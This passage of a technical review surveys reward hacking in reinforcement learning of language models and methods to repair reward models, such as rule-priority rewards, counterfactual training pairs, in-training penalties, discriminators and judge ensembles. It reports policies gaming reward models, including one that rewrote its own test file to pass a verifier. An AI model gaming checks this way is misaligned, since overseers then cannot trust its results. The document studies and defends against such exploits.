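Pronesti and colleagues note that a weighted sum would let the reward model partly compensate for the rule's errors. Giving the rule strict priority prevents this, so it is worthwhile only if the rule is more reliable than the reward model. Accepting wrong answers is the worse kind of error, because it puts them in the top band. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, nearly all responses eventually passed the verifier, although very few were correct. Giving the verifier strict priority over a reward model would not have prevented this.

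Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, tie the two signals together differently. They train policies to answer questions by searching the web's equivalent of a fixed library, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A rule checks whether the final answer exactly matches the reference, but no rule can judge the intermediate searches. A generative reward model scores each of those steps from 0 to 1 using principles such as relevance and consistency. The method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), then combines the step's score $\hat r_{p,t}$ with the final verdict $r_o$, which is 1 or 0:

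$$r_{p,t} = \hat r_{p,t} + r_o - 1$$

A step keeps its score if the final answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so 0.9 becomes −0.1 and 0.3 becomes −0.7. No step in a failed search can therefore earn a positive reward, whereas HERO gives the best failing responses a reward slightly above zero. Xu and colleagues report that combining the two signals without this normalisation made training severely unstable.

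PPR uses PPO, so it does not standardise rewards within a group. But PPO compares rewards with a critic's predictions, so a step that gets −0.1 can still have a positive advantage if the critic expected −0.5. The reward model therefore keeps some influence over failed searches. PPR may also be exploitable in successful searches, where each extra step adds a reward of zero or more. A policy that reliably finds the answer could earn more by continuing to search until it reaches the limit on turns. A right answer in different words fails the exact match, so PPR scores every step that led to it as part of a failed search.

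### Why gains on Qwen models need a second model family

Some policies improve even when the reward contains no information. According to *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far each update can change a token's probability, which favours habits the policy already has. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions as computer code without running it, and their answers are more often right when they do. Random rewards increased the frequency of code-writing from 65% to over 90%. The same kinds of reward often brought no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

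This matters for HERO because HERO provides a signal in groups where the rule provides none. If almost any update helps a Qwen policy, HERO could beat the rule just by producing more updates, even if the reward model ranked the failing responses no better than chance. With OctoThinker, a policy from the Llama family, HERO's averages were 2.0 to 5.6 points above the better of the two baselines, and those gains are harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Qwen models.

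Testing a second model family is only a partial safeguard, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. The paper argues that the limit on updates can't be what teaches the policy. It also cites a study in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. A more direct control, which Tao and colleagues did not try, would replace the reward model's scores with random numbers inside the same bands.

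G3PO and VeriGate later tested designs related to HERO's but did not replicate HERO itself, and both used only Qwen policies. G3PO's mathematics results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained 21 points when trained with random rewards.

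## Can the reward model itself be repaired?

Bounding the scores leaves their order unchanged, and a rule-based check corrects the order only between responses that receive different verdicts. To remove the remaining ranking errors, developers have to change the reward model or correct its scores with new information during training. Many repairs look good on *fixed responses*, which are existing texts that the reward model ranks or chooses among. Training a new policy against the repaired model is a harder test because it can expose errors that the repair missed.

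### New training pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to a preference dataset. To make the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a pair in which the better answer is known.

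The other kind teaches the reward model to ignore style. Rewriting an answer in a new style can change its content by accident, so CROME normally keeps both answers and replaces the question with an unrelated one. Neither answer now addresses the question, so the pair is labelled a tie, however much the answers differ in length or layout. If Δ is the difference between their scores, a tied pair adds

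$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the loss. This is lowest when the scores are equal.

Such pairs would be easy to make in mathematics, because two solutions to the wrong problem are usually equally wrong. They would also penalise reward models that ignore the question when judging a solution. However, a reward model could learn to detect when an answer doesn't match the question and give all such answers the same score, while still preferring longer answers when they do match.

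The results suggest the lesson carries over at least partly. Starting from Gemma-2-9B, CROME raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that compares pairs, and from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley–Terry model. The pairwise version also beat RRM, an earlier method of adding training pairs, on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

In best-of-N selection, a GPT-4 judge preferred CROME's choice to an ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases when they chose among 4 responses and 45% when they chose among 32. Srivastava and colleagues interpret consistent gains at large N as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features. But at every N, CROME won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties, so its lead grew only because ties became less common. These results come from fixed responses and best-of-N selection, not from policy training.

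*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for errors in the specific reward model being repaired. To find good responses that score too low, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it chooses among the policy's most likely next tokens, favouring those that lower the reward model's score. The response should still be good, because every token was a plausible choice for that policy. To find bad responses that score too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score.

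REFORM keeps a new good response only if the reward model scores it below the rejected response in the original pair, and a new bad response only if the reward model scores it above the preferred one. It pairs each new response it keeps with the original response it was compared to, then retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs together. Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, which enlarged each dataset by about 10%.

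On two datasets about helpful and harmless responses, REFORM made reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalised words. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points, which is within the noise for 512 examples.

Pathmanathan and Huang also trained new policies using the repaired reward model, with PPO and DPO. A Gemini model judged their responses slightly less harmful than those of policies trained with the original reward model. But the PPO run used early stopping, so it does not show whether a policy would have exploited the repaired model with more training.

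REFORM would be hard to apply to difficult mathematics. A policy trained to be harmless usually writes harmless text, but training cannot guarantee that a policy's solution to an olympiad problem is correct. Each new example would need to be checked, and the reward model is used on these problems because checks are scarce or unreliable.

### Changing what the reward model learns from a pair

Another approach keeps the training pairs and changes the reward model's structure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The first is meant to hold what determines quality, and the model computes the score from this part alone. The second is meant to hold features such as length and flattery. An extra output is trained to predict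 the preferred response from the second part, while that part is trained to make the prediction fail. A further term in the training loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

This method needs no list of spurious features, but the data may not be enough to identify them. If longer solutions are more often correct in the training data, length helps predict the label. Training would then tend to remove information about length from the second part, and the first part could encode it instead. A penalty on the amount of information in the first part discourages this, but a feature's benefit to prediction may outweigh the penalty.

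Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM was less sensitive to length and flattery and led to better policies under PPO. One of their two tasks was mathematics, with reward models trained on pairs of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. CausalRM is therefore a closer match to AceMath-RM than most of the repairs in this section, which were tested on conversation or safety.

StepFun trains its judge with an extra model, MetaRM, which penalises right verdicts reached by flawed reasoning. MetaRM changes how the judge learns but does not score the policy's responses. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports gains in ablations that ran for 200 reinforcement-learning steps. That is short for a test of reward hacking, because the deceptive policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges began to improve quickly only after 700 steps or more.

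### Calibrating a judge with labelled responses

Fine-tuning can correct the overconfidence of process reward models, but those tests did not train a policy on the corrected scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor did so with their decision model, which judges answers without seeing a reference answer. They asked the judge each question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results, to remove any preference for the option listed first. They then adjusted the averaged probability *p* with two fitted constants, *a* and *b*:

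$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \ln \frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

About 100 labelled responses were enough to fit such constants in their tests on fixed responses. For the training runs, they fitted the constants on 1,024 labelled responses to MATH problems and did not change them afterwards.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards, changing nothing else:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
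|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same-size judge reading ordinary token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model's gain of 4.65 points was almost the same as the answer key's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during training, so there was no sign of reward hacking. The result comes from one run per reward, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy.

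The experiment does not show that calibration produced the gain, because both judges in the table were calibrated and Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy on the uncalibrated scores for comparison. With *a* above zero, the formula keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a ranking error. It can still affect training by changing the gaps between scores, which mattered because advantages were not divided by the group's standard deviation. The decision model's better ranking may explain its success.

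The judge became overconfident on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, as described earlier. Training the policy on only these problems for 50 steps raised its MATH500 accuracy to 74.1% with rewards from the judge and 75.3% with rewards from the answer key. The difference is not statistically significant, but the judge-trained policy also learned more slowly on the training problems.

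In this run, correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than if the answer key had scored them 1 and 0. This was partly due to overconfidence, but the reward also gave partial credit for the share of a solution that came before its first error. A wrong answer with the average progress score that the judge gave to failed attempts would have earned about 0.26 even if the judge had been certain it was wrong.

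Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but have not tested this. Recalibration would make the judge's probabilities more accurate but would not necessarily improve training. If a right answer scores 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, halving the odds of both lowers the scores to 0.43 and 0.11. The gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.32, which weakens the learning signal.

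The judge's error labels did contain useful information about these problems. When the policy restarted failed solutions just before the step the judge had marked as the first error, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were about equal. Adding the judge's partial credit to the answer key gave 75.7% on MATH500, slightly but not significantly above the answer key alone.

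### Retraining on the exploits a policy has found

When a policy exploits a reward model, developers can use its responses to find what to fix. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on a policy that writes the next reply to a patient in clinical counselling. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, not on checked answers.

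In an earlier run, a language model had identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favour, including stacking several questions together. The team then built new training pairs, each with two replies to the same prompt. They labelled one reply as better if it showed none of these habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and the other showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000.

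The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the original (78.6% against 78.5%). When the team trained a fresh policy against it, the reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, rose and then fell as before. The exploits in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones.

This is the most direct evidence that repairing known errors is not enough. The retraining seems to have removed many of the original exploits, but the policy learned others. The way the team built the pairs may have contributed, because every preferred reply had to score highly under the original reward model. The new data could therefore reinforce any errors missing from the list of 20 habits.

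The experiment covers one round of retraining on one task. Two runs against the same reward model might produce somewhat different lists of exploits, so part of the change may be due to chance. An outcome-trained reward model could respond differently, because a program can label new pairs on checkable problems without using the old reward model's scores.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward while the policy trains, with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and is told which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable habits that recur in responses to different prompts and can propose one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every response for the habits on the current list. The reward becomes

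$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit *j* and 0 otherwise, and λ was 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on counselling and, in a separate run, on short stories. The table shows benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and averaged over steps 150 to 200, along with the reward model's average score over those same steps.

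| Task and reward | Best | Late average | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores might have favoured replies without the penalised habits. However, a different judge, Kimi-K3, also scored the later policies higher with penalties (4.05) than without (3.59).

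Dynalize also helped when the team used the retrained reward model. It is faster than retraining because a new penalty takes effect within the same run, but it can penalize a habit only after the habit has appeared in several responses.

If all 16 responses in a group trigger a penalty, subtracting the group mean cancels it. If a habit raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty λ, it still increases the policy's net reward. Some common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

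The method also depends on a language model recognising that a habit is bad. Repeated openings are easy to spot, but subtle gaps in proofs are harder to catch, especially if they take a different form on each problem. The checking model can also make mistakes, and running it on every response increases the compute needed for training.

### A discriminator that learns alongside the policy

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use example solutions instead of written penalties. They train a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the policy's responses from a set of demonstrations, and keep training it as the policy changes. The reward is

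$$r = v \times D$$

where *v* is 1 if a verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise, and *D* is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration.

They tested this with a verifier that the policy could cheat. The policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It had to return one file with its solution and another with the test, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from the language model o4-mini, and 10% of them included rewritten tests.

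The policy soon learned to cheat when trained on the verifier alone. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to a final rate of 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. When the policy first learned from the demonstrations and then trained on the verifier alone, the final rate of cheating was more than 96%, even with a KL penalty.

The formula for an ideal discriminator helps explain the rise and fall. If a kind of response makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and π of the policy's responses, then

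$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

When 10% of the policy's responses cheat, the same rate as in the demonstrations, a cheating response gets a *D* of 0.5. When 90% cheat, *D* falls to 0.1 for cheating responses and rises to 0.9 for honest ones. An exploit therefore earns less reward as it spreads, whereas a fixed reward model would keep giving it the same reward. This account is incomplete, because an ideal discriminator would not push cheating below the 10% rate in the demonstrations, and the policy ended well below that.

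The discriminator learns what demonstrations look like, not whether a response is correct. When Damani and colleagues trained a bug-fixing policy using only the discriminator, its fixes were small, like human ones, but its accuracy did not improve. A discriminator could therefore discourage odd phrases and padding in mathematical solutions, but would probably miss a wrong solution written in the usual style.

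The discriminator can also pick up spurious features of its own. When trained on complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between short and long. Training was more stable when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone. The method also needs a verifier and demonstrations, and both may be missing on the hardest problems.

### Combining several judges

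If different judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce the error. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, with language models scoring each response against a rubric. They evaluated the trained policies on the English part of HealthBench.

| Judges used in training | How scores were combined | HealthBench score |
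|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

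A plain average of the two judges' ratings did worse than the better judge alone. The gains appeared when the team also dropped responses on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. It dropped a response by setting its reward to the group mean, which gives it an advantage of zero. The confidence weighting gave more influence to a judge that put most of its probability on one rating.

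The size of the gain is uncertain. In a test on 1,000 prompts with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the score was 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Dropping 2% of responses is unlikely to lower the score by 0.04, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the gain. On GPQA, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

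Dropping disagreements cannot remove errors that the judges share. Write judge *j*'s error on a response as $s + u_j$, where *s* is common to all the judges and $u_j$ is specific to one. If the specific errors are independent, with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and *s* has variance $\sigma_s^2$, the error of an average of *K* judges has variance

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The difference between two judges' scores is $u_1 - u_2$, so a shared error produces no disagreement to detect. If both judges overrate padding, they will agree on padded responses, and training will reinforce the padding.

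A preference for length may be one such shared error. Policies trained with four judges wrote responses that were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the untrained policy's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty more than halved the average length and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. That test cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, which put long ones at a disadvantage, but the extra length wasn't necessary for a good score.

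Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove biases that the judges share. Two versions of AceMath-RM would therefore make a poor ensemble, since they had similar training data. Liu and colleagues add that the method could discard a response when one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses.

### Repeated repairs and fresh labels

Baldo and colleagues' result does not make repair pointless, because the exploits that remain may be harder to reach. Suppose a habit appears in a share *p* of the reference model's responses and scores *d* points above everything else. Under the KL-penalised optimum, it takes over half of the policy's responses when

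$$d = \beta \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

*d* has to be 2.2β for a habit found in 10% of responses, and 13.8β for a habit found in one in a million. Removing the common exploits can therefore make a reward model safe for longer training or a weaker KL penalty, even if rare exploits remain. This argument fails if each repair reveals another exploit that is just as common. In the counselling experiment, one round of repair did not prevent a decline within a run of similar length.

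A few checked answers from the new task might help more than a better general-purpose reward model, but this depends on how developers use them. A small number can improve calibration. With 100 labelled programs, the decision model's expected calibration error on code fell from 0.142 to 0.090. But calibrating with labels does not make up for a weak judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that, on a mixed set of fixed responses, the decision model with no labels had a better Brier score than either a judge of the same size or a Skywork reward model calibrated with 1,600 labels.

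Labels can help more when they are used directly in the reward. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted responses and correcting the updates prevented a near-total collapse. This method needs new labels throughout training because the policy's responses keep changing.

Developers can also use a small set of checked answers to decide when to stop. With 100 answers, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most five percentage points, so developers could notice a collapse like the one in Tao and colleagues' failed run, but not a loss of two points.

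For counselling or creative writing, a checked label is an expert's opinion, and experts may disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses with a shared rubric. New labels on such tasks can still expose obvious exploits, such as the word "galactic" in every story, but detecting a small loss of quality takes more labels.
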